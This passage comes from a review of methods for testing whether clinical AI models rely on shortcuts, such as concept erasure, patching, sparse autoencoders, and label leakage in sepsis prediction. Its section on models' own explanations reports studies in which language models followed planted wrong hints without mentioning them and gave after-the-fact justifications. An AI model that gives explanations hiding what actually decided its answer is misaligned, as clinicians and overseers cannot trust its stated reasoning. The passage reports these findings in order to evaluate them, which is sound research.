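A probe can decode $n$ perfectly from both models. But on the cough patient's note, where $m$ and $n$ are both 1, the spotter scores 2 and answers "yes", while the reader scores −2 and answers "no". If we set $n$ to 0 inside the models, the reader's answer changes to "yes" and the spotter's score stays at 2. The spotter represents the negation but doesn't use it, so more training in recognising negation wouldn't correct its answer.

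Real models don't keep a concept in one labelled number, so researchers have to find it first. The simplest form of concept erasure takes the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and removes that component from the activations:

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

The model then continues from $h'$ instead of $h$. If its answer changes much more than it does when we remove a random direction, the model was probably using the information.

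An unchanged answer after an ablation is harder to interpret. *Refit the Probe* (2026) says in its full title that single-direction ablation "is not a necessity test". A model may store negation along several directions, so removing one may not change the answer because the others still encode the negation. Training a new probe on the altered activations helps, because if it can still detect the negation, the erasure was incomplete.

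A newer method, LEACE, removes all the information about a concept that a linear classifier could use, but information stored in a nonlinear form can remain. Erasure can also remove too much, since a direction that separates negated from affirmed diseases may also separate healthy from sick patients.

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) tested how well LEACE and other methods estimate the effect of a symptom on a model's diagnosis. They defined a causal model in which a disease produces symptoms, and had GPT-4o write a medical forum post for each invented patient. They then changed one symptom, worked out the consequences for the others, and had GPT-4o write the post again. They took the difference between the tested model's answers to the two posts as the true effect.

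One measure, order-faithfulness, is the share of comparisons in which a method ranks two effects correctly. LEACE scored 0.46, about the same as guessing. The best method, which scored 0.75, doesn't intervene on the model. It looks for a similar post in which the symptom is different and compares the tested model's answers to the two posts. The test is somewhat unfair to erasure, because changing one symptom in the causal model can change others, while erasure aims to remove just one. Still, an erasure result on its own is poor evidence about which symptom most affects a model's answers.

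### Activation patching and sparse autoencoders

Activation patching replaces part of one run with the corresponding part of another, so the model works with activations that it really produced. A tester could run a model on "X-ray shows no pneumonia" and on "X-ray shows clear pneumonia", and save the activations from both. The tester then runs the first sentence again but inserts the activation for the word "pneumonia" at one layer from the second run. Let $d$ be the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". The share of the difference that the patch transfers is

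$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{negated}}}{d_{\text{affirmed}} - d_{\text{negated}}}$$

If $d$ is −2 for the negated sentence, 3 for the affirmed one and 1 after the patch, that share is 3/5, or 60%. Repeating this for every layer and token shows where the difference between the sentences affects the answer.

The map shows where patching changes the model's answer, but not what information the patched activation carries. A model that only reacts to the word "no" would also have such places. To test whether the patch carries negation in general, the tester could take the activation from a differently worded sentence, such as "pneumonia was ruled out", and see whether it has the same effect. Patching also has the redundancy problem, since a later layer may recover the original information from unpatched tokens. And although both runs are real, combining them may produce a state that the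 model never reaches by itself.

Both erasure and patching require the tester to choose a concept or a pair of texts in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to break activations down into features without being told what to look for. It approximates each activation as a sum

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

where each $d_i$ is the fixed direction of a feature and $f_i$ is its strength in this text. Training penalises the autoencoder for a poor approximation and for using many features at once, so most of the $f_i$ are zero for any one text. A researcher reads the passages in which a feature is strongest, gives it a name such as "negated finding", and switches it off by subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the activation.

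A feature's name, such as "negated finding", is the researcher's guess. A feature that responds to "no evidence of" and "denies" may not respond to "is ruled out", in which case it works like an incomplete list of trigger phrases. The autoencoder may also split negation into several features, such as one for symptoms and one for diagnoses, so switching off one leaves the others active. The features also don't capture the whole activation, and the model can still use the part they miss. A tester who switches off "negated finding" and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the model ignores negation.

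### Making a model forget chest pain

Erasure can also be done during training. In 2021, Feder and colleagues introduced CausaLM, which trains a language model to lose one concept while keeping its other abilities. Jordan and Shetty (2025) applied it to chest pain in *Quantifying Symptom Causality in Clinical Decision Making*. They turned simulated patient records from DDXPlus, which MedEinst also uses, into dialogue.

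They gave a BERT model an extra output that predicts whether a text mentions chest pain. During training, this output tries to improve as usual, but a "gradient reversal" layer flips the signal that it sends back to the rest of the model. The rest of the model should therefore learn to make chest pain undetectable. Jordan and Shetty then froze this model and trained a final layer to predict a probability for each of 49 diseases. They measured the effect of chest pain as the difference in average predictions between an ordinary BERT and the one that had supposedly forgotten it:

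$$\text{TReATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(\phi(X))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(\phi^{C}(X))\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the ordinary representation of a text $X$, $\phi^{C}$ is the one without chest pain, and $f$ turns a representation into disease probabilities. On 15,000 test patients, the four largest effects were 0.27 for bronchitis, 0.21 for anaemia, 0.13 for a type of fast heart rhythm and 0.12 for myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease.

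It is unclear whether the model forgot anything. The error of the chest-pain output fell from 0.627 to 0.53 during training. A falling error normally means that a model got better at its task, but Jordan and Shetty take this one as a sign that the model got no better at detecting chest pain. The drop could also mean that the output had only learned how common chest pain is, since always predicting the right base rate would give an error of 0.53 if about 22% of the texts mentioned it. A new probe on the finished model would have settled the question.

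The effects are hard to believe. An average difference of 0.27 means that one of the two models gave bronchitis an average probability of at least 27% across all the patients, which seems far too high for one disease out of 49. All the published effects are positive. But each model's probabilities add up to 1, so the differences across diseases should cancel out. The published effects must therefore be absolute values, so we can't tell whether chest pain made bronchitis more or less likely.

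The comparison also involves two separately trained models, which may differ for reasons unrelated to chest pain. CausaLM allows for a control concept that the model must keep, but Jordan and Shetty left it out for simplicity. They also identified chest pain by keywords such as "chest", so the model may have had to forget other complaints in the same part of the body. The study is large, with more than 65,000 training texts, but it provides little evidence about how a model uses chest pain in a real note.

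### Negation and masking in embedding space

*Embeddings to Diagnosis* (Vijayaraj, 2025) presents LAPD, a method for detecting when a small edit to a note moves it across the boundary between two diagnoses inside a model. Vijayaraj masked or negated the medical terms in a note, replaced them with synonyms, or changed the numbers by 5 to 15%. The test used 100 synthetic notes covering seven diagnoses and 90 real notes from MIMIC-IV. Five language models, including GPT-4o mini and MedGemma 27B, diagnosed the original and edited notes.

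The embeddings (vectors that represent a whole text) came from two older models, ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer, rather than from the five tested models. A simple classifier then predicted the diagnosis from a compressed version of the embeddings. LAPD therefore can't show what happens inside GPT-4o mini or MedGemma, and Vijayaraj acknowledges that the fixed embeddings may not match the tested models' representations.

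The reported values of the main measure also don't fit its definition. The paper defines the "latent diagnosis flip rate" as the share of notes for which the classifier's diagnosis changes after the edit. With no edit, the rate should be zero, but the paper reports 91%, and the rate falls as the edits increase. Elsewhere Vijayaraj describes this fall as the classifier no longer following the language model's diagnosis. The figures make sense if they measure how often the two diagnoses agree.

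| Edit applied to all suitable terms | Synthetic notes, before and after | Real notes, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | 91% → 35% | 69% → 42% |
| Negated | 91% → 71% | 69% → 42% |
| Replaced with synonyms | 91% → 73% | 70% → 60% |
| Numbers changed | 91% → 89% | 69% → 68% |

On the synthetic notes, synonyms reduced the agreement almost as much as negation did, although only negation changes the meaning. On the real notes, negation clearly reduced it more than synonyms did. Neither result shows whether the diagnosis changed for the language model, the classifier or both. We also don't know which changes were mistakes, because no clinician diagnosed the edited notes. A note with every symptom masked may no longer have a right diagnosis.

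### Varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute

ShorT (short for "shortcut testing"), an older method from chest imaging, connects what a model encodes with the errors it makes. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained many versions of a classifier that detects fluid around the lungs on X-rays. Each version had a second output that predicted the patient's age. They strengthened, weakened or reversed the training signal from this output to control how much information about age the model kept, which they measured with a probe. They then checked whether unfairness, meaning differences in error rates between ages, rose and fell with the amount of age information.

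With the original data, models that encoded age less strongly were slightly fairer. The correlation between the probe's error and unfairness was −0.22 across the trained models. It strengthened to −0.67 when the researchers selected patients so that those with fluid were on average 11 years older than those without, and disappeared when they balanced the ages.

The results also show that a probe isn't enough to tell how unfair a model is. A probe could predict age about equally well from models trained on the balanced and the biased data, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Yet performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced data and by 47% after training on the biased data.

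It is less clear how strong a correlation must be to indicate a shortcut. For a skin classifier that detects acne, the correlation was −0.18 (p = 0.07), and Brown and colleagues conclude that shortcut learning doesn't explain its unfairness. Yet they count a correlation of −0.22, which is hardly stronger, as a shortcut. ShorT also needs dozens of retrained versions of a model, so it tests a way of training rather than a finished model.

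A developer could do the same with clinical notes by varying how strongly a classifier encodes the hospital department and checking whether its errors on negated diagnoses change. They could also reverse the training signal during fine-tuning to suppress an artefact.

In audits of text models, "probing" sometimes means measuring only the model's output. For example, Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, changed the patient's race and sex in 98 sentence templates and measured the probability ClinicalBERT gave to words such as "agitated" or "refused". Of 32 significant differences, 21 ran in the opposite direction to the word frequencies in the training notes, and Soetan concludes that the model itself creates most of the bias. But if the directions were random, we would expect 16 to do so, and 21 isn't clearly more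 than that.

### Attribution scores

Attribution methods such as SHAP divide a prediction among the parts of the input. LIME, another common method, fits a simple model to the predictions for slightly altered versions of one input. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) points out that these methods highlight the features that most influenced a prediction but don't reveal what association the model has learned. In a note that says "pneumonia confirmed", "pneumonia" would get a high score in both of the tiny models above, although only one of them accounts for negation.

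The scores are more useful for finding suspicious features, as when SHAP highlighted the examination field containing "wheeze present". But even the ranking of features can be wrong. For one model on the *LIBERTy* disease data, the three most influential symptoms were sensitivity to light, facial pain and dizziness. ConceptShap, which calculates Shapley-based scores for concepts instead of words, included only one of these, dizziness, in its top three.

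### Models' own explanations

Language models can also explain their answers in words, often through a chain of thought, which is a series of steps written before the answer. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) summarises two general studies that found unfaithful explanations. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues steered models' answers with biasing cues that the explanations never mentioned. Arcuschin and colleagues later found that models also justified their answers after the fact when given ordinary prompts, at rates that differed widely between models.

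Afolabi and colleagues tested this on 100 MedQA questions by adding a hint that named a wrong option as the correct answer.

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 27% | 74% | almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 17% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 15% | 85% | almost never |

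A model that follows the hint isn't necessarily reasoning badly, because it may be treating the hint as an instruction from the user. But if its explanation leaves the hint out, readers can't tell from it which cue decided the answer. Afolabi and colleagues searched the explanations for set phrases and may have missed subtle acknowledgements, though spot checks agreed with the search. The hint was also unusually blunt, and a model might mention a much less conspicuous cue, such as a department's template, even less often.

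In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues had the models support each step of their reasoning with an exact quotation from the question. They then removed the quotations one at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. They call this a lower limit on how much the cited evidence mattered, because removing one quotation at a time misses effects that appear only when several are removed together.

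They also report that removing a step helped more often than it hurt, but this compares rates in groups of very different sizes. ChatGPT-5, for instance, had only 8 wrong answers that a removal could correct and 92 right ones that it could spoil. For all three models, removals spoiled more answers than they corrected, so overall accuracy fell slightly.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited the questions and checked whether the written reasoning changed too. They changed the patient's age or sex, negated a finding or reversed a description of severity. In one example, they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about preventing acute mountain sickness, but Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer. Reasoning counted as changed if it mentioned the new word. Across the models whose reasoning was visible, 72.9% of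 the edits changed neither the reasoning nor the answer.

Two clinicians found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of the 197 edited questions they checked, so the unchanged answers don't support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the visible reasoning is largely decorative. Good reasoning may also leave out a detail, such as the patient's age, if it has no bearing on the answer. The mountain sickness example is more serious because the reasoning contradicts the question.

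Xu and colleagues also found that accuracy hardly changed when they corrupted the reasoning or told the models to answer without any. The models could still see the question, so they may have solved it again and ignored the corrupted steps. The models with visible reasoning were small (7 to 14 billion parameters), and the three commercial models didn't provide reasoning text for the main measure.

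A correct answer does not guarantee a faithful explanation. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found in a test on 150 MedQA questions that correct answers often had lower causal faithfulness than incorrect ones. Redundant evidence might partly explain this, since wrong answers often have fewer supporting findings and change more easily.

The drug-use task would allow a more direct test of explanations in clinical text. For some notes of patients who drink, deleting the mention of alcohol changes the model's answer from drug use to none, so we know one cue that the answer depended on. For these notes, the explanation "the patient drinks, so drug use is likely" would be medically unsound but faithful. An explanation that cites documented drug use would be both inaccurate and unfaithful. Counting the two kinds would show how often a reader could detect the shortcut from the explanation alone.

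## Prediction models in hospitals: the clinicians' own conclusions as input

The tests described so far treat each note as finished, but a hospital record grows hour by hour. A model that predicts what will happen to a patient uses whatever staff have entered by the time of the prediction. Some of those entries exist only because a doctor has already recognised the illness. A model can score well by relying on these entries, even when its predictions add nothing to what the doctor already knows.

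### A record hour by hour

A hypothetical patient comes in for a hip operation, catches pneumonia on the ward and develops sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's reaction to infection damages its organs.

| Time | What happens | What the record then contains |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 3 March, 10:00 | Admission | Admission note: "No cough, chest clear" |
| Thursday 6 March, 07:40 | A nurse finds the patient drowsy and breathing fast | Vital signs, nursing entry |
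| 08:10 | The doctor suspects an infection | Nothing new |
| 08:20 | The doctor orders blood cultures and a lactate test | Two orders, no results |
| 08:55 | The doctor orders an antibiotic | A drug order |
| 09:40 | The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis | Abnormal results |
| 11:30 | The doctor writes a progress note | "Sepsis, likely from pneumonia" |
| Wednesday 12 March | Discharge | Summary: "developed sepsis on day 4" |
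| Thursday 20 March | The billing office codes the stay | A code for sepsis |

Researchers usually count a sepsis prediction as early if it comes before the patient meets the criteria for sepsis. An alert at 09:30 would therefore count as a success, even though the doctor had suspected an infection 80 minutes earlier and ordered the antibiotic 35 minutes earlier. The antibiotic order alone could have triggered the alert. An alert at 07:45, based on the patient's drowsiness and breathing, might have led to earlier treatment.

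The prediction time $t$ is the moment at which someone is supposed to act on the model's output. The model's input should then be

$$x_t = \{\, e : a(e) \le t \,\}$$

where $e$ is an entry and $a(e)$ is the time at which it became visible in the record. That can be much later than the time the entry describes. The progress note above might carry the time of the 9 o'clock ward round, and billing codes often belong to the admission as a whole, with no time of their own. For a prediction at 07:45 on Thursday, the developer has to exclude the orders, the progress note, the discharge summary and the codes, and use the admission note as it read that morning, without later amendments. For a prediction at discharge, such as whether the patient will be back within 30 days, the summary is allowed if the doctor has finished it by then. The codes still aren't.

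Removing late documents such as the discharge summary from the input still leaves in the antibiotic order, which is in the record at 09:30. A model that relies on the order will perform as well on the ward as it did in testing, but its alert is useless to the doctor who placed the order.

Doctors often order a laboratory test because they suspect something, so the order is informative even before the result arrives. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) lists this among the biases of hospital laboratory data. Its model fills in missing results before making a prediction, but information about which tests the doctors ordered remains partly accessible to the model.

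### Sepsis scores before and after treatment begins

The best-known evidence concerns the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The first version was a logistic regression on data in the record. It didn't read notes, but its inputs included antibiotics. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 77,582 admissions to the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. The model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and the hospital sent an alert when the score was 6 or higher.

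The researchers took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off and moved the cut-off earlier. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests as signs that staff had recognised the sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, staff placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Septic patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
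|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the criteria and before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians had acted, the model flagged one septic patient in five, and the patients it flagged were about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient in the hospital. Of the individual orders, the blood culture mattered most. Counting only scores from before the culture was ordered gave an AUROC of 0.53, compared with 0.61 for scores from before fluids were ordered. Kamran and colleagues also count the use of such orders as label leakage, although the orders would be available in real use.

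The method may explain why the AUROC of 0.47 is below chance. The septic patients met the criteria a median of 5 hours into their stay, which is enough time for about 15 scores. Patients without sepsis never met them, so their highest score could come from any point in a median stay of 86 hours, or about 258 scores. If the scores were independent random numbers, the septic patient would have the higher maximum in only 15 of 273 pairs, or 5%. Real scores change slowly, so the effect must be far smaller, but it still makes a useless model look worse than chance. Some of the fall from 0.87 to 0.47 probably comes from giving septic patients fewer chances to score high. The 20% isn't affected, because it involves only septic patients.

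The same version did little better in two county emergency departments in 2023, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. It raised an alert at some point in 41% of the 5,433 visits with sepsis, but its sensitivity was only 14.7% within a six-hour window around the sepsis, and the median lead time was 0 minutes.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, based on decision trees and adjusted to each hospital's data. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using it, and more than 100 still used the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits in four health systems, using scores the model had produced in live use. They also moved the cut-off to the time of the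 first order for an antibiotic, a lactate test or a culture.

| Health system | AUROC before the sepsis criteria | AUROC before the first order | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis, at that score | Median lead over clinicians, in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% | 7.1 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% | 3.4 |
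| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% | 1.4 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% | 3.2 |

The AUROC falls by only 1 to 3 points, so the new model doesn't depend much on those three kinds of order. This is an improvement over the old version, which also performed worse on the same data. But the gap between the two Michigan studies (0.47 and 0.80) exaggerates the improvement, because they used different definitions of sepsis and different patients. Earlier outside tests of the old model gave AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

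The new figures have their own weakness because the definition of a case depends partly on clinicians' suspicion. Wong and colleagues used Sepsis-3 criteria, which require organ damage and a suspected infection, and they counted an infection as suspected if staff had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. A septic patient whom nobody suspected therefore counts as not having sepsis. The study measures how well the model predicts which patients doctors will treat, and it can't measure whether the model finds the septic patients they miss.

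The alerts were also live, so an alert could prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. Those orders help to classify the patient as a sepsis case, and the alert is then counted as a correct prediction. The rate of sepsis stayed in line with earlier years at all four sites, so this effect was probably not large.

The differences in AUROC between sites may be due more to the patients than to the model. At Emory and MetroHealth, which have the highest AUROCs, half of the patients without sepsis left within about five hours. Patients with minor complaints are easy to distinguish from those with sepsis, and a short visit gives the model little time to produce a high score. When Wong and colleagues instead evaluated each score separately by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUROCs were between 0.75 and 0.86.

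A model's measured performance also depends on which order counts as recognition. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), stopping the evaluation at the first culture or antibiotic order didn't lower the AUROC for Sepsis-3, but stopping at the first lactate order lowered it to 0.75. At Michigan, lactate was the first of these orders in 47% of septic admissions, so a study that treats only antibiotic orders as recognition will often date it after the doctor is already worried.

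Even the Sepsis-3 onset comes late by clinical standards. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians who read descriptions of eight real cases and, on average, would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before that onset. Clinicians reading a case in a sepsis survey probably suspect sepsis sooner than they would on a busy ward. Still, a model that alerts three hours before onset may do so four hours after a good doctor would have started treatment.

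### Admission notes made from discharge summaries

Models that read text have the same problem, but it is harder to see because individual sentences aren't dated. Few admission notes are publicly available, so van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration*, built them from the discharge summaries in MIMIC-III. They kept the sections whose content is known at admission: chief complaint, present illness, medical history, medications on admission, allergies, physical examination, family history and social history. Doctors checked this choice of sections. Everything else was deleted, including the account of the hospital stay, which left 48,745 notes of about 400 words each.

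Some of the remaining sections still contained phrases such as "patient deceased", which nobody could have written at admission, so the researchers filtered these out. A filter can't remove subtler effects of hindsight. A doctor who finishes the history at discharge knows which symptoms turned out to matter, and may mention only those. Comparing the rebuilt notes with real admission notes for the same patients would show how much hindsight affects them.

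Their best model, CORe, predicted 1,266 diagnosis codes with an average AUROC of 83.5%. Most of the coded diseases already appeared in the text, so the team scored mentioned and unmentioned diagnoses separately and got 87.1% and 82.4%. They conclude that the model also learned to predict unmentioned diagnoses. The small gap supports this, but as in EarlyDx, the two groups contain different diseases. An unmentioned diagnosis can also be evident from other parts of the note. For example, metformin in the medication list strongly suggests that an earlier doctor had already concluded that the patient has diabetes.

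In predicting deaths in hospital, CORe scored 84.0%, and a simple classifier that used only word frequencies scored 79.2%. The team infers that most notes contain clear hints of a higher risk. Doctors who examined a sample of 20 notes found that the model sometimes missed much more direct evidence. It didn't predict a higher risk of death when vital signs were life-threatening, such as a temperature above 105°F, and it predicted alcohol dependence from the phrase "abstinent from alcohol".

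One competing model, DischargeBERT, predicted deaths slightly better than CORe, scoring 84.5%. Its developers had trained it on all the discharge summaries in MIMIC-III, including the full summaries of the test patients. They didn't train it on the outcome labels themselves, but the summaries included how each stay ended. For this reason, van Aken and colleagues marked its results as slightly advantaged.

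### Forecasting from case reports

The order of events is even harder to recover from published case reports, because they are written by people who already know the outcome. A report may open with the final diagnosis and return to the first symptoms later. Without a time for each event, a model may use information that wasn't available at the moment of prediction, an error that Noroozizadeh, Kumar and Weiss (2025) call causal leakage in *Forecasting Clinical Risk from Textual Time Series*.

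In one study, language models turned 2,319 reports on sepsis patients into lists of timed findings. For each cut-off, the researchers hid the later findings and tested whether models could predict if each of the next eight would occur within an hour, a day or a week. The best fine-tuned model reached an F1 of 0.65 on the one-day question, and the best prompted model reached 0.46.

Hiding later findings depends on dating each finding correctly. If the language model dates a positive blood culture to admission when the result came on day 3, the input contains the answer. The task is also easier than forecasting on a ward, because all eight findings did occur and only their timing is unknown.

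The reports may also have been in the tested models' training data. To check, the team included RedPajama, whose developers left PubMed out of its training text. It scored 0.35 on the one-day question, within the range of comparable models (0.27 to 0.48). The team finds this somewhat reassuring, but the models differ in size by a factor of ten or more and the largest scored highest, so the comparison can't separate the effect of memorization from that of size. The team also tested some models on reports published after those models' training ended, which is a more convincing check.

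### Later years and other hospitals

Jiang and colleagues had access to the hospital's own records, so the Lang1 models use original notes rather than rebuilt ones. The models predict death and length of stay from the same admission notes, and readmission from the discharge note. For readmission, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on notes ending in May 2021 and tested them on notes from 2024. They also tested readmission prediction on the Boston records in MIMIC-III, where the version fine-tuned in New York scored only 1.2 AUROC points below a version fine-tuned in Boston.

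These tests can detect local shortcuts. If a model had relied on one New York department's template, its AUROC should drop in Boston, where that template would be missing. The small gap suggests that the model didn't rely mainly on such cues, although the New York version also had far more training examples, which may have made up for some of the loss.

A shortcut that both hospitals share passes every test of this kind. Suppose a rule flags every patient for whom someone has ordered an antibiotic. At hospital A, this applies to 80% of septic patients before they meet the criteria and to 10% of the others. For a yes/no rule, the AUROC is

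$$\frac{1 + \text{sensitivity} - \text{false-positive rate}}{2} = \frac{1 + 0.80 - 0.10}{2} = 0.85$$

If the doctors at hospital B work the same way, the rule scores 0.85 there too, and again the following year. If we count only the time before the first antibiotic order, it flags nobody and scores 0.5 at both hospitals. Good results at a second site show that a correlation is stable, and this one is stable because doctors everywhere order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis.

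The Lang1 results on deaths may involve a shared cue of this type. Zero-shot models did poorly on the other tasks, but DeepSeek R1 reached 94.2% on deaths without labelled examples, close to the fine-tuned Lang1-1B at 95.9%. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the warning signs of death resemble those in published medical literature. Alternatively, some notes may state the prognosis outright, for instance by recording that the family and doctors have agreed on comfort care only. A model would then need only the reading ability that Lang1 acquired without labels. Deleting such statements from the test notes would help decide between the two explanations. The tests across time and sites can't do this because they leave the notes unchanged.

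To match an older model, the study's team cut notes off after 512 tokens. Doctors usually put their assessment and plan at the end of an admission note, so the cut must have removed many of their conclusions. Giving zero-shot models the complete notes didn't change the AUROC significantly. This is incidental evidence against a strong dependence on the final assessment, at least for these models, but the history at the start of a note can contain conclusions too.

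### When curated variables contain the answer

Replacing free text with a short list of clinical variables doesn't remove the problem. Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* that variables chosen by experts can also be shortcuts. ARDS, or acute respiratory distress syndrome, is a severe lung failure that hospitals often fail to record. To find past cases among 1,953 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV, the team used a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts medically meaningful concepts, such as how badly each organ is failing, and then derives the diagnosis from them.

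Their example of a risky concept is a ratio of blood oxygen to inhaled oxygen below 300. The definition of ARDS includes a low ratio, so the concept partly restates the label. Their general point is right, but this example can't cause the problem in their own data, because they included only patients with a ratio below 300. The concept is therefore true of every patient, with or without ARDS.

To make the model rely less on such variables, they added concepts that Llama 3 extracted from the notes, such as pneumonia, heart failure and fluid in both lungs on the X-ray. Performance rose by roughly 10 to 20%. In a separate group of 50 patients, the prediction model found 20 of the 21 ARDS cases (95%), up from 12 (57%).

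Narain and colleagues say the notes reduce leakage because doctors wrote them independently of the labelling. But the labels came from a clinician who had read the free-text notes, X-ray reports and heart scans. One of the added concepts is Llama's overall impression, based on the discharge summary, of whether the patient had ARDS. If a doctor wrote "ARDS" in the summary, the clinician probably relied on that when assigning the label, and the model now receives it as an input.

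In one of the study's cases, Llama reported pneumonia and ARDS for a patient without ARDS, and the model then gave the wrong diagnosis. Switching off the ARDS concept alone corrected the diagnosis. Llama also processed long summaries in pieces, and a concept counted as present if the answer was "yes" for any piece. An early suspicion of ARDS could therefore count even if a later sentence ruled it out.

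The team reports that the mutual information between the predicted and true labels almost tripled, and treats this as evidence of less leakage. But mutual information measures how well the predictions match the labels, so copying the diagnosis from the summary would raise it too. A better check would be to drop the ARDS concept, mask the word in the summaries and retrain. The tool can still be useful for labeling old records, because that is an extraction task and the tool should use a documented diagnosis. However, the results can't support the claim that notes protect a model from shortcuts.

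### An order for the tests

The order of the tests matters, because a mistake in an early one makes the later ones hard to interpret.

1. Fix the prediction time, and reconstruct the record as it stood at that moment. If the developer can't establish when an entry became visible, it's safer to leave it out.
2. Split the cases by whether staff had already written down the diagnosis or acted on it. *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* does this by checking for a sepsis screening order or a blood culture within 30 minutes of triage.
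3. Test the model in a later period and at another site, keeping the split. This is also how a hospital finds out whether it can adopt another's alert threshold. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would catch far fewer than 60% of its cases.
4. Edit the notes. Mask the written diagnosis, reverse it, and change details that shouldn't matter.

The second step can change a result completely. If we compare each group of cases with the same patients without the disease, the overall AUROC is the average of the groups' AUROCs, weighted by their share of the cases. Suppose staff had already acted in 85% of cases, about as often as at Michigan, and that a model scores 0.90 on those and 0.55 on the rest. Then

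$$0.85 \times 0.90 + 0.15 \times 0.55 \approx 0.85$$

The overall figure looks good, but the model is almost useless for patients whose sepsis nobody has noticed. Splitting the patients without sepsis as well allows a harder test: whether the model can tell which patients have sepsis among those for whom a doctor has ordered a blood culture. If it can, it provides information beyond the doctor's suspicion.

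Edits come last because they are laborious and because interpreting their results depends on the first step. If the input contains text written after the prediction time, a correct response to a reversed diagnosis shows only that the model can extract the answer from the text.

Wong and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for reporting studies of prediction models, updated for AI. Good reporting helps readers find the prediction time and the inputs, but it doesn't fix a badly chosen prediction time. The four steps are therefore still necessary for a study that followed the guideline.

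### When a clinician's judgment is legitimate input

A doctor's suspicion is among the best evidence in the record, and hiding it from a model wastes information when the person using the prediction didn't make that judgment or needs the prediction for a different decision. A bed manager who wants to know how many patients will still be in hospital on Friday should have a model that uses every diagnosis and drug order. A readmission model that runs at discharge can use everything the doctors concluded during the stay.

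The reply fails for an alert meant to make a doctor suspect an illness. Donna Tjandra, who co-wrote the Michigan study, explains in Smith's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that data recorded after the doctor already suspects the illness can make a model look strong even if it helps no one in practice. Staff who keep getting alerts about patients they're already treating may also start to ignore the alerts.

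Other models fall in between and combine the doctor's judgment with other evidence. A developer can train a second, very simple model on the orders alone and compare the two. If the orders-only model has an AUROC of 0.84 and the full model 0.85, the full model adds almost nothing to the staff's own judgment. If the full model reaches 0.92, it uses that judgment and improves on it.

Even then, the model depends on doctors continuing to behave as they did in the training data. If doctors begin to trust the alert and wait for it before ordering a culture, the model loses the evidence behind the alert. It will also give its lowest scores to the patients staff tend to overlook, because nobody has ordered anything for them.

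## Retraining models to rely less on shortcuts

Once a test has revealed a shortcut, a developer can retrain the model to rely on it less. Retraining also helps check whether the model was using the shortcut. Suppose a classifier appears to use a department's template, and the developer suppresses the template during training. If the original classifier relied on the template, the retrained one should do better on notes where the template no longer predicts the diagnosis. On notes where it still does, the retrained classifier should do about as well as before, or slightly worse, because the template helped there. Other results would suggest other explanations.

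| Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on changed data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same or slightly lower | Higher | The original model relied on the shortcut |
| Higher | Higher by a similar amount | The remedy helped in some other way, for instance by reducing overfitting |
| Same | Same | The model never used the shortcut, or it now uses another one |
| Lower | Lower | The remedy removed useful evidence |

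The changed data have to break the suspected correlation. Notes from a new hospital usually break it, but the hospital's patients, templates and record software also differ, so a gain on those notes doesn't show which shortcut the retraining removed.

### Notes in other caregivers' styles

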